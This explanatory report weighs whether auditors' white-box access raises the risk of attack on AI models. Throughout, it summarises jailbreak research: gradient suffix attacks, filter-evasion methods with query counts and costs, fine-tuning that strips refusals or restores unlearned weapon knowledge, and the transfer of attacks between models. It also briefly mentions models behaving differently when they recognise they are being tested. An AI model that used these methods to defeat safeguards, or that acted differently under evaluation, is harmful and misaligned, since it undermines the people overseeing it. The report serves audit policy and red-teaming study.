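# Does giving auditors white-box access raise the risk of attack on an AI model?

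## What does white-box access give an auditor, and how could it lead to an attack?

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system by people who did not build it. They check whether the system, and increasingly the company behind it, meets stated safety and security standards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now works with auditors from the nonprofit METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, lists METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Governments also run testing bodies, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

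*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025 most evaluators could only send a model inputs and read its outputs, and only a select few had more access. Many auditors now want white-box access, which means access to the numbers inside the model as well as to its answers. Auditors can use those numbers to find faults that they could not find by questioning the model. The same numbers might also help someone break the model's protections or steal the model.

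### Inside the model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how vaccines work. The software splits the question into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists go through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, the values the model learned in training, and passes the results to the next layer. These intermediate results, called activations, change with every prompt, while the weights stay the same.

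At the end of the stack the model gives every token it knows a raw score, or logit, for how well that token would continue the text. A standard formula turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

Running the model's calculation backwards produces gradients. For each input number or weight, the gradient shows how much a chosen result, such as the logit of the word that would open a refusal, would rise or fall if that number changed slightly. Developers use gradients to train models, and an attacker can use them to search for an input that makes a refusal less likely.

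Logits let an auditor calculate the probability of a particular reply instead of estimating it from repeated samples. If a model produces one particular dangerous reply once in 10,000 tries, an auditor who draws 1,000 replies will miss it about nine times in ten. An auditor with the logits can find that reply's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

Activations help an auditor find out what information a model has picked up from a conversation. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user. An auditor with only black-box access can collect conversations and look for signs of pandering, such as answers that change when the user mentions being conservative or liberal. White-box access also lets the auditor train a small classifier to guess the user's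 politics from the activations. If no classifier can do it, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander to the user's politics. The classifiers' failure is much better evidence that the model isn't pandering than a large number of harmless conversations would be. Casper and colleagues admit that such methods are imperfect.

With the weights, an auditor can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples. This shows whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it. Often the ability was only hidden. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safety training.

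Gradients make the search for failures efficient. Someone without access to them can estimate a gradient by changing one input value at a time and watching the output, but this takes about 10,000 queries for a 100 by 100 pixel grey image. With access, a single backward pass is enough. Text is harder to work with because words can't be changed by small amounts, so gradient methods for language models use the gradient as a hint about which words to swap.

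### How much access is "white-box"?

Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as logits or selected activations. White-box access gives the auditor full access to the model, including its weights. Casper and colleagues add a fourth category, de facto white-box access, in which the auditor can run any white-box analysis through an interface but cannot copy the weights.

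Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed scheme in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. It has three access levels, and each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Querying the model before release, including earlier training checkpoints and a "helpful-only" version without refusal training; reading its raw reasoning; switching filters on and off | System prompt, dual-use topics in the training data, design and performance of the safety filters | At least 20 business days |
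| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tuning on the auditor's own data; control over how the software picks tokens; log-probabilities; the filters' responses | Tool configurations, detailed evaluation methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 (white-box) | Full access to activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning towards any goal the auditor specifies; direct access to the filters | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds, collections of adversarial prompts | More than 20 business days |

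AL3 is compatible with de facto white-box access but does not include a copy of the weights. Charnock and colleagues expect companies to reduce the risk by keeping the weights on their own servers or bringing auditors on site. Whether someone has a copy of the weights matters more for the risk of attack than what the access is called, because a copy gives them the whole model permanently, while an interface allows only certain operations, and only until the company closes the account.

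Papers also define these labels differently. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues reserve it for white-box and de facto white-box access. Charnock and colleagues' general taxonomy lists activations under grey-box access, yet an auditor gets them only at AL3. Anyone judging the risk of an audit therefore needs a list of the operations the auditor is permitted to perform.

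Some of the most dangerous kinds of access come at the lowest level, AL1, where an auditor can already query a version of the model with no refusal training and with the filters off.

### Safeguards, and what it takes to get past them

Safeguards are anything that stops a deployed model from giving harmful help. An adversarial input is an input designed to make a model fail, and a jailbreak is an adversarial input that gets past a model's safeguards.

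Developers build some safeguards into the model's weights by training it to refuse certain requests, so it computes a refusal the same way it computes any other answer. Other safeguards are outside the model. Input and output filters, usually separate, smaller models called classifiers, check the user's request or the draft answer and block what looks dangerous. Companies also check accounts and can ban users who keep trying to get dangerous answers.

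With the main model's gradients, an auditor can search directly for inputs that get past its trained refusals. Those gradients carry no direct information about a separate filter, which an attacker on the public service must also get past. This is why Charnock and colleagues list access to the filtering classifiers separately. But a thief who runs stolen weights on private machines faces no filters or account checks, and can fine-tune the refusals away.

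### Four routes from access to attack

The simplest route to an attack is misuse by the auditor. Charnock and colleagues imagine a malicious evaluator who wants help with a cyberattack and asks the helpful-only model, which does not refuse requests. An evaluator might also find a jailbreak and sell it instead of reporting it. White-box access widens what a dishonest auditor could do, but an auditor only needs to send prompts to get help from a model without refusals, so limiting auditors to black-box access would not prevent this kind of misuse.

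An intruder who takes over an honest auditor's account or laptop can do whatever the auditor could. If the auditor could only query the model through a logged interface, the company can notice strange behaviour and cut the connection, and the damage depends on how quickly it does so. Cutting the connection doesn't help if the weights were stored on the laptop, because the intruder already has them.

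Weights can leak when someone copies the file, or when someone rebuilds the model from the signals it returns, which researchers call model extraction. The core of a layer is a multiplication, $y = Wx$, where $x$ is the input list of numbers, $y$ the output list and $W$ the weights. Someone who sees both $x$ and $y$ for enough different prompts can solve for $W$ with ordinary linear algebra. Casper and colleagues warn that an interface that withholds the weights but returns certain products of weights and activations may still reveal the weights. They also think that sharing a small subset of the weights is unlikely to pose much of a security risk. They therefore consider a rule against sharing weights neither necessary nor sufficient for security.

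A leak of this kind is permanent. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) found that developers who publish a model's weights cannot revoke existing copies and, by default, do not see what people do with them. The same would hold for stolen weights once they spread.

A company's own staff also have access to its model and could leak it. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be more likely than auditors to take know-how to a competitor, because AI companies constantly recruit from one another. They are less sure that a company could enforce its security rules as strictly on visiting auditors as on employees.

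The last route to an attack is through the audit's findings. An audit records weaknesses, such as inputs that worked, data that stripped out refusals, and kinds of request that a filter misses. Charnock and colleagues note that this material could help attackers if auditors stored it badly or leaked it. Publishing it before the weaknesses are fixed can have the same effect. Anyone with an account on the public service can then use the weaknesses, so an audit can help an attacker even if the auditor's access is secure. Black-box audits produce findings too, though probably fewer.

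### Added risk

All four routes are possible, which says little about how much they matter. Attackers were at work before any auditor arrived, and the risk worth counting is the difference the auditor makes:

$$\text{added risk} = \text{attack risk with auditor access} - \text{attack risk without it}$$

The idea of "marginal risk" comes from the debate over open-weight models, which anyone can download. Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging these models by the risk they add to what closed models and older technologies, such as web search, already make possible. In their six-step method, the analyst names the threat, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence of extra risk, assesses how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions. They checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six may have been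 right about the danger, but on their own they did not show that open models increased it. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically measure models against a baseline of existing risk.

In an audit, unlike an open release, a company gives access to only a handful of people and can later revoke it. The comparison still works the same way, and its baseline has two parts.

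Attackers already have two routes that don't involve an auditor. The first is the public interface, where anyone with an account can try to jailbreak the deployed model. Kapoor and colleagues caution against assuming that a closed model's defences are sound. The second is open-weight models. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026 and put it three to six months behind the leading models. An attacker can download an open-weight model, read its activations, compute its gradients and train away its refusals. The attacker can use that model for the harmful task itself, or as a surrogate on which to develop attacks in the hope that they will transfer, or also work, on a closed model.

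The baseline is high, but it varies by model. A thief gains little by stealing a closed model that can do little more than a free one. A leak adds the most risk when the model is the first that can do something dangerous, since even a three-month lead could then matter a great deal.

White-box attacks are stronger than black-box ones, but that alone doesn't make white-box audits risky. Suppose an auditor with access to a model's gradients gets 90 of 100 harmful requests past its trained refusals with the filters off, while a patient attacker on the public service gets 40 through. With the filters on, only 30 of the auditor's 90 inputs succeed, and 20 of those cover requests the attacker could already get answered. If every one of the auditor's inputs leaked, attackers would gain 10 requests, going from 40 to 50. If the chance of such a leak is one in fifty, the expected gain is 0.2 requests.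 If the company also uses the findings to repair the model, and the number of requests the attacker gets through drops from 40 to 35, the audit has lowered the risk.

With different numbers, the added risk could be large, for example if there are no filters, the auditor is careless and the company never fixes anything. Stolen weights need a separate calculation, because a thief can get all 100 requests answered. The right comparison in that case is with the best open-weight model. The added risk depends on how strong the attack is in the auditor's hands, how likely it is to leak, what share of attacks still work on the public service and how quickly the company fixes them.

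### What evaluators and companies disagree about

Evaluators ask for deeper access because they doubt what shallow tests can show. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for access equivalent to an employee's. Apollo Research argues that testing only the finished model comes too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using the model internally, long before release. It also points to evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested and perhaps behave differently. Casper and colleagues add that a weak audit can itself do harm by leading the public to trust a system that hasn't earned it.

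Companies cite security and trade secrets as reasons to limit access. Anthropic says it shows some safety information only to selected evaluators, instead of publishing it, because some of it could be useful to malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. How much evaluators should see remains contentious. When OpenAI announced its own safety programme in November 2026, safety researchers complained that it fell far short of what the company had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

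Some academics share part of the companies' caution. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare a black-box auditor to someone who can crash-test a car, and an auditor with the weights to someone who can also inspect every component. They regard black-box access as the minimum for any audit and accept that many audits need more. But they point out that stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system, and that overly broad access could make a company lose its competitive edge or let bad actors exploit the system's weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues are less worried, and consider AL2 clearly feasible for companies today and unlikely to pose significant security risks, though they accept that AL3 carries the most risk.

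Casper and colleagues suspect that companies also limit access because a deep audit might reveal poor performance or sloppy risk management, and bring embarrassment or lawsuits. The two reasons that companies do give need separating, because only one concerns the risk of attack. A leaked training method could be worth a fortune to a competitor but would be almost useless for writing jailbreaks. A leaked list of a filter's blind spots would help someone write jailbreaks, so it counts towards the added risk of attack.

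## Do gradients make a language model's safeguards easier to break?

Gradients help attackers a great deal when they attack a model through images and much less when they attack it through text, because they can make smaller changes to an image than to text.

Many vision models take images of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the image is a list of 150,528 numbers. Suppose an attacker wants to raise some score $L$, such as the logit of a wrong label, and needs to know how much each number affects it. Without gradients, the attacker has to estimate each effect separately, by changing that number by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$:

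$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + \varepsilon e_i) - L(x)}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $x$ is the image and $e_i$ picks out its $i$-th number. Estimating the whole gradient this way takes 150,529 queries, including one for the unchanged image. A forward pass followed by one backward pass gives the same information. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, count a backward pass as about twice the computation of a forward pass, so the two together take about as much computation as three queries.

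An attack repeats this step as the image changes, so over 500 steps an attacker without gradients would need about 75 million queries. Other methods can estimate a rough gradient from outside with fewer queries, but Casper and colleagues regard them as inefficient versions of white-box attacks. These methods also work best when the service returns a number. If it returns only a label or a sentence, a tiny change to one pixel will almost always leave the answer unchanged, and the formula then gives zero.

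### Why gradients help less with text

An attacker on the public service can change text only by swapping whole tokens from a fixed vocabulary, usually of 30,000 to 150,000 entries. With 100,000 entries, there are about two million ways to change one token in a 20-token string.

The gradient $g$ can rank all of these swaps at once, using the approximation

$$L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + g \cdot \delta$$

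where $\delta$ is the change in the list of numbers that represents the token. The approximation is good when $\delta$ is small. Replacing one word with another is a big jump, so the ranking is only a rough guide, and the attacker still has to run the model on a shortlist of swaps to see which ones help.

The best-known attack of this kind is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023. In the version that Ehghaghi and colleagues ran, each step spends about three units of computation on the gradient and 128 on testing candidate swaps, so most of the work is trial and error. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each to optimise 20 tokens. That is 256,000 queries with gradient access, more than an outsider would need to estimate the full gradient of an image once.

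### From images to chatbots

Early research on adversarial inputs dealt mostly with images, where attacks that used gradients easily broke defences. Nasr and colleagues recall that simple algorithms that needed little compute broke defences for image classifiers far more effectively than any human could. When language models arrived, researchers expected the same methods to work on them.

At first, gradients didn't make safeguards easier to break. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested two white-box text attacks that tried to make models produce toxic words by changing up to 30 tokens. The stronger attack succeeded in up to 84% of cases on GPT-2, an old model with no safety training, but in at most 8% on Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid toxic output. The weaker attack succeeded in 1% of cases on Vicuna. The researchers then adjusted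 the pixels of pictures given to three open models, and this attack succeeded every time, including against a version with safety training.

The attacks may have done poorly on text because Vicuna was robust or because the attacks were weak. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built test cases with known solutions. They used brute force to find short strings that made GPT-2 produce a particular unlikely token, then gave the two attacks the same problem. The attacks solved only 11% and 3% of the cases, and only 31% and 10% when allowed ten times as many tokens. So the attacks were weak, and their failure was little evidence that Vicuna was safe. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text attacks would succeed where these had failed.

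Attacks that use gradients can break the safeguards of small language models. *TAO-Attack* (March 2026) reports that a new gradient method and an earlier one both had a 100% success rate against three open models on a standard set of harmful requests. Under a stricter test, the new method succeeded 92% of the time on Llama-2-7B and 100% on Mistral-7B. On Mistral-7B it needed 86 steps on average, compared with 406 for the earlier method. These are old models with about seven billion weights each, and their only safeguard in these tests was their training to refuse.

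### Gradients against other methods

A 100% success rate doesn't show that the attacker needed gradients. For that, someone has to attack the same models without them.

In June 2026, Ehghaghi and colleagues compared GCG, which uses gradients, with two black-box attacks, using 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a common benchmark. One black-box attack has a second language model rewrite the request after each failure, and the other wraps the request in stock templates. Each attack had ten steps, and a separate model judged whether the answer was harmful. The table gives the share of requests that produced harmful answers.

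| Model | Gradient attack | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, after its first round of fine-tuning | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 54% | 79% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73% | 97% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 67% | 75% | 83% |

The gradient attack was outperformed on every model in the table. It also needed more computation to reach a 50% success rate on Qwen2.5-7B, using about 400 trillion arithmetic operations, compared with 39 trillion for rewriting and 23 trillion for templates. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested, with half a billion weights, to the seven-billion version, the computation needed rose twentyfold for the gradient attack and less than threefold for the template attack.

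But ten steps is very few for an attack designed to run for 500. The experiment measured each attack's early progress, while a patient auditor or thief would care more about what it can eventually achieve. In a test on a safety filter, *Claudini* (2026) allowed each attack up to $3 \times 10^{17}$ operations, about 750 times what the gradient attack needed to reach 50% on Qwen2.5-7B.

*Claudini* is also the best recent evidence that gradient attacks can still be improved. It gave AI agents, such as Claude Code, a library of more than 30 published attacks and let them repeatedly write and test new ones. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that companies can use to filter inputs and outputs. On 40 queries about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that the agents had not seen, the best published method got 48% past the filter. The agents' best method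 got 80% past it, and a second independent run reached 75%.

The other target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The agents' best methods succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after tuning. The agents mostly recombined old ideas, and the *Claudini* researchers don't regard the result as a step change in jailbreak strength. They also point out that the new methods work only with gradient access. Still, estimates of the danger of gradient access based on last year's attacks will probably be too low.

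### Search, reinforcement learning and people

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The team used gradients, reinforcement learning (which trains an attacking model by rewarding its better attempts), automated search and human testers, and achieved success rates above 90% against most of the defences.

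This study directly compares a gradient attack with another method on only one defence, although people often have it in mind when they argue that attackers don't need gradients. Against that defence, RPO, which adds a protective text to the prompt, the gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning 98%. The team used no gradients on the other 11 defences, so the paper doesn't show how well they would have worked there. For each defence, the team chose the attacks they thought most likely to work, and they considered gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable". This was an informed judgement, as Nicholas Carlini, who ran the gradient attacks, had also led the 2023 study.

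The human testers did best. More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes by trying to trick AI agents through prompt injection. The team could compare people with automated search on 29 combinations of model and defence. The search succeeded on 69% of them within 800 queries, and the human testers, taken together, succeeded on all 29. Only three people tried every combination. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

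Some of these attacks were not fully black-box, because they used numbers that an ordinary user usually doesn't see. In the attack on RPO, the reinforcement-learning method scored each attempt partly by the probability the model assigned to the harmful text, which many public services don't return. In the attacks on separate filters, the search used the filter's confidence score as well as its decision, and it got past three of the four filters more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time.

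Other attacks in the study worked from ordinary outputs. Search succeeded at least 95% of the time against two defences that rely on careful prompting, using the model's visible behaviour and another model's assessment of it. Nasr and colleagues therefore give good evidence that attackers can break many published defences without gradients. It is less clear whether attackers could also do without scores, at least against filters.

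### What happens when the attacker sees only yes or no

The strongest commercial safeguards return very little information. An attacker sends a request, and the filter either blocks it or lets it through. If the filter blocks every attempt, the attacker can't tell whether the latest one came any closer to getting through.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) attacked two such filters: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the filter that checks inputs to OpenAI's GPT-5. Human testers had already spent more than 3,700 hours on Anthropic's system and found only one fully successful attack. According to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, most earlier automated attacks could not work in this setting because they needed gradients, confidence scores or written feedback, while the new attack needed only the filter's yes-or-no answer.

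The attack beat both filters, and the jailbreaks it found also worked on harmful questions that had not been used to develop them. UK AISI graded the answers by checking for specific technical details. With Anthropic's classifiers in place, the average score rose from 0% to 25.5%, or to 68% when the researchers also used basic methods for getting better answers out of the model. For GPT-5's filter, the average was 75.6%. The attack took about 660,000 queries and cost $330 on Anthropic's system, and took 800,000 queries and cost $210 on OpenAI's.

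The $330 bill understates how hard the attack was, which weakens the argument that gradients add nothing. That amount would stop few attackers, but UK AISI spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with help. The accounts used for the OpenAI attack were also exempt from bans. On a standard account, so many blocked requests would probably have got the user banned long before the attack was finished.

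Gradients would help with these difficulties. An attacker who has the filter's gradients can learn something from every attempt, including the blocked ones, and doesn't have to send hundreds of thousands of suspicious requests to the public service. *Claudini* reports an 80% success rate against OpenAI's open filter, which shows that such attacks can work on a modern safety classifier. Anthropic's classifier may be much harder to fool, so we can't infer from this result how well the attacks would work on it.

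The main model's gradients would have saved UK AISI much less work than the filters' gradients. The team got past the model's own refusals with a basic jailbreak that a person had found, and it reports that such jailbreaks are much easier to develop than attacks on the filters.

### Attacks that change the model

Every attack described so far in this section produces an optimised input, a piece of text or an image that anyone can send to the deployed model. The term "white-box attack" also covers attacks that change the model itself, for example by fine-tuning its weights or adding numbers to its activations while it is answering.

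*SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaking research, groups together attacks that exploit a model's internal features. One of them, PoEx, uses gradients from a hidden layer to make a model produce instructions that a robot can carry out. Another, SABER, inserts optimised numbers between the model's layers. A user of a public chatbot can't carry out an attack like SABER, because running the altered model requires either the weights or an interface that allows such changes.

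Some companies sell a fine-tuning service to the public, which gives outsiders a limited way to change a model's weights. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on as few as ten examples could jailbreak OpenAI's GPT-3.5. For most deployed models, though, an attacker outside the company can change only the input.

The main evidence on altered models comes from Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight "unlearning" methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to try to remove knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon. The resulting models, plus one published model, gave them 65 to attack. They used five attacks that optimise or rewrite the input and six that tamper with the model. They measured success with a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about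 25%.

The original model scored 70% on this test. After unlearning with the most successful method, it scored 26%, so the knowledge seemed to be gone. The best input attack raised the score only to 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. Most of the knowledge was still in the weights, and none of the five input attacks could recover it.

Fine-tuning was the most effective kind of tampering, and it was quick. Every fine-tuning attack used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps. With six of the eight unlearning methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. Only one method resisted most of the fine-tuning attacks, and it had damaged the model so badly that the output was often not fluent.

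### What tampering predicts about ordinary attacks

Che and colleagues argue that even a company that keeps its weights secret should care about tampering attacks, which outsiders can't carry out on its model, because they help predict attacks that outsiders can carry out.

Researchers compared the better of two fine-tuning attacks on each of 65 models with the best of five input attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of them. They then tested a secret input attack from UK AISI that most of the research team had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60. Fine-tuning a model therefore gives an auditor a cautious estimate of what an unknown input attack might achieve, but not a guarantee, because the estimate was too low for the other five models.

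The estimate can also be far too high. The model scored 28% under the best input attack and 66% after tampering, so a company that relied on the tampering result would be preparing for a danger that no known input creates. That may be wise for a model that could help with biological weapons, but it would be expensive to do for every minor fault.

The effects of milder tampering were more proportionate to a model's vulnerability to input attacks. When the researchers disturbed models' activations, removed some of their weights or fine-tuned them on ordinary Wikipedia text, the models whose safeguards weakened most also tended to be the most vulnerable to input attacks. Adding tampering results to a statistical model with four predictors improved the correlation between predicted and actual vulnerability to input attacks from 0.77 to 0.83. The gain was useful but modest, since the results of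 other input attacks were already good predictors.

The evidence is narrower for jailbreaks. Che and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine versions of the same Llama model, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to work better than the input attacks, but with only nine models the researchers found no clear evidence of a reliable correlation between the two kinds of attack. The whole study used one small model family, so the same numbers may not hold for a much larger model.

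The risk an audit adds depends mainly on what an attacker could do with its results. If an auditor reports that 16 steps of fine-tuning restored a dangerous ability, an attacker who reads the report learns that the ability is still there. That might encourage the attacker to keep trying, but the report doesn't give them an input that works, whereas a leaked list of optimised inputs would.

### Do gradients add little because black-box attacks already work?

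The evidence is fairly strong that gradients don't make a model's trained refusals easier to break. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' experiment, black-box attacks took fewer resources and succeeded more often than white-box attacks. Without using gradients, Nasr and colleagues broke most of the 12 defences they tested. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that UK AISI had found a jailbreak for every system it tested.

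However, these results can't show how much gradients would help against a harder target, because if a black-box attack gets 97% of requests through, no other attack can do much better. Safeguards have been getting harder to break. Davies reports that the time UK AISI needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, while those for other harmful content took ten minutes.

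What matters to an attacker is the cost of the cheapest attack that works. Gradient access saves the attacker

$$\text{saving} = \max(0,\ C_{\text{black-box}} - C_{\text{gradient}})$$

where each $C$ is the cost of the cheapest successful attack of that kind. For Qwen2.5-7B, the black-box cost was 23 trillion operations and the gradient cost 400 trillion, so the saving was zero. Ten minutes to seven hours is a 42-fold increase. If the black-box cost rose by the same factor and the gradient cost stayed where it was, the black-box attack would take about 960 trillion operations, and gradients would save the attacker more than half of them. This is only an illustration, since Davies measured hours of work and Ehghaghi and colleagues measured computation.

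One result suggests that better safeguards may not make both black-box and gradient attacks harder. When Qwen3-4B received extra safety training, the success rate of the better black-box attack fell from 98% to 83%, while that of the gradient attack rose from 36% to 67%. The black-box attack still succeeded more often, but its lead shrank from 62 percentage points to 16. Ehghaghi and colleagues think this happened because the developers had trained the model on adversarial prompts in natural language, and the gradient attack finds strings of tokens that look nothing like them. The result comes from one small model, but it shows that safety training can protect a model against the attacks it covers while making it easier to break with gradients.

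Gradient attacks, however, become more expensive as models get larger. The twentyfold rise in cost came from going up to only seven billion weights, and the leading commercial models are probably far larger. A criminal with a few rented chips might be unable to afford a gradient attack on one of them. An auditor working on the company's own hardware would have fewer such problems, and once the auditor had found a working input, using it would cost almost nothing.

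None of these studies compares a gradient attack with a black-box attack on the same leading model with its filters switched on, which is the comparison that matters most. Without it, the claim that gradients add little is well supported for trained refusals but doubtful for strong filters. UK AISI needed 660,000 yes-or-no answers to beat Anthropic's filter. When Nasr and colleagues also gave their search a filter's confidence score, its successful attacks on three weaker filters typically took 20 to 30 queries, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main model. Much of that difference must come from the filters' strength, but some probably comes from the score. If so, an auditor's grey-box access to a filter could be more useful to an attacker than full white-box access to the model behind it.

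## Do attacks built on one model work on another?

The more often attacks built on open-weight surrogates transfer to closed models, the less an auditor's access adds to what attackers already have.

Results vary widely. Some attacks built on small open models have succeeded against a commercial chatbot most of the time, while others have failed even on a larger model from the same family.

### Why an attack might transfer

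The usual explanation is that models trained on similar data come to represent it in similar ways. A model's representation of a prompt is the set of activations it computes for that prompt. Prompts with related meanings tend to have similar activations, and safety training makes use of this structure. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that they could largely describe refusal in several open models with a single direction:

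$$v_{\text{refusal}} = \text{average activations on harmful prompts} - \text{average activations on harmless prompts}$$

Adding this direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model answer harmful ones. A jailbreak can have the same effect as subtracting it, using only text. A second model trained on much the same web pages probably groups requests in a similar way, so text that moves a harmful request away from refusal in one model may do so in the other.

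Models also grow alike through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers.

### The 2023 attack on commercial chatbots

The best-known evidence of transfer comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced GCG. They used gradients to find suffixes, short strings of tokens added after a harmful request, and optimised each suffix on 25 requests at once. For two of the suffixes they used two sizes of the open chatbot Vicuna, and for a third they added two sizes of the open model Guanaco. They then tried the suffixes on closed models with 388 other harmful requests. The table shows the share that succeeded.

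| Closed model | No suffix | Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The fourth suffix was the other three joined together. The last column counts an attack on a request as successful if any of the four suffixes worked, which is reasonable because a real attacker can also try several. PaLM 2 had an extra disadvantage because the researchers sampled eight answers from it each time and counted the attack as successful if any was harmful.

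The attack largely failed on Claude 2, but Zou and colleagues warned against concluding that newer models were simply more robust. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which made it a rough copy of GPT-3.5. That may explain why the suffixes worked best on GPT-3.5. Zou and colleagues suggested testing this explanation by distilling other closed models, such as Claude, and building attacks on the copies.

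They also found that as they optimised the suffix for longer, the attack kept getting better on the open models, but its success on the closed models eventually began to fall. The suffix had started to exploit quirks that the closed models didn't share.

### Why later tests found less transfer

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) optimised suffixes on the same combinations of open models and tested them on 13 open models. Some suffixes transferred to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. On Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and one version of Starling-7B, the average increase in success rate was zero.

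The two studies differed in three ways. Many of the requests in Zou and colleagues' benchmark were near-duplicates, and Meade and colleagues used a more varied subset. They also used a separate model, Llama-Guard, to judge whether each answer was harmful, whereas they say the earlier study relied on matching strings of text. String matching can count an answer as a successful attack when it begins agreeably but contains nothing harmful. Finally, six of the 13 models Meade and colleagues tested had gone through preference optimisation, a form of safety training in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. These six were by far the hardest to attack.

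Meade and colleagues scored the suffixes on the same requests they had used to build them, which made the test easier in one respect. Suffixes built on Llama-2-7B still didn't work on Llama-2-13B, or the other way round. Even a direct attack on Llama-2-13B raised the success rate by only four percentage points on average, so there was often little effect to transfer.

Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They put little weight on either result, since OpenAI could have patched its models in the meantime. They claim only that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes, not that none exist. A later version of the paper, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, makes the milder claim that GCG's suffixes are "not consistently transferable".

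Natural-language jailbreaks transferred better even among these older models. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compared GCG with PAIR, a black-box attack that rewrites prompts. PAIR's attacks built on Vicuna transferred better than GCG's to every model except GPT-3.5. The thesis attributes this to PAIR's use of meaningful text, which exploits weaknesses that models share because they train on similar data.

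### Images transfer worst

Gradient attacks through images almost always work on the model they were built on, but hardly ever on another. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested such attacks on more than 40 open models that take both images and text. Every image they optimised on a single model jailbroke that model but no other, even when the two shared a language model or an image-processing component. Each image they optimised on eight models at once jailbroke all eight, but no model outside the group.

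They had Claude 3 Opus rate how harmful and how useful each answer was, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those for text suffixes. But the gap between the attacked models and the others was too large to be due to the scoring method.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image may leave the attacker too much freedom. With a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, there are about $10^{104}$ possible 20-token suffixes, while a 512 by 512 colour image has about $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$ possible versions. With so many images to choose from, an attacker can easily find one that works on eight particular models by exploiting quirks that other models don't share.

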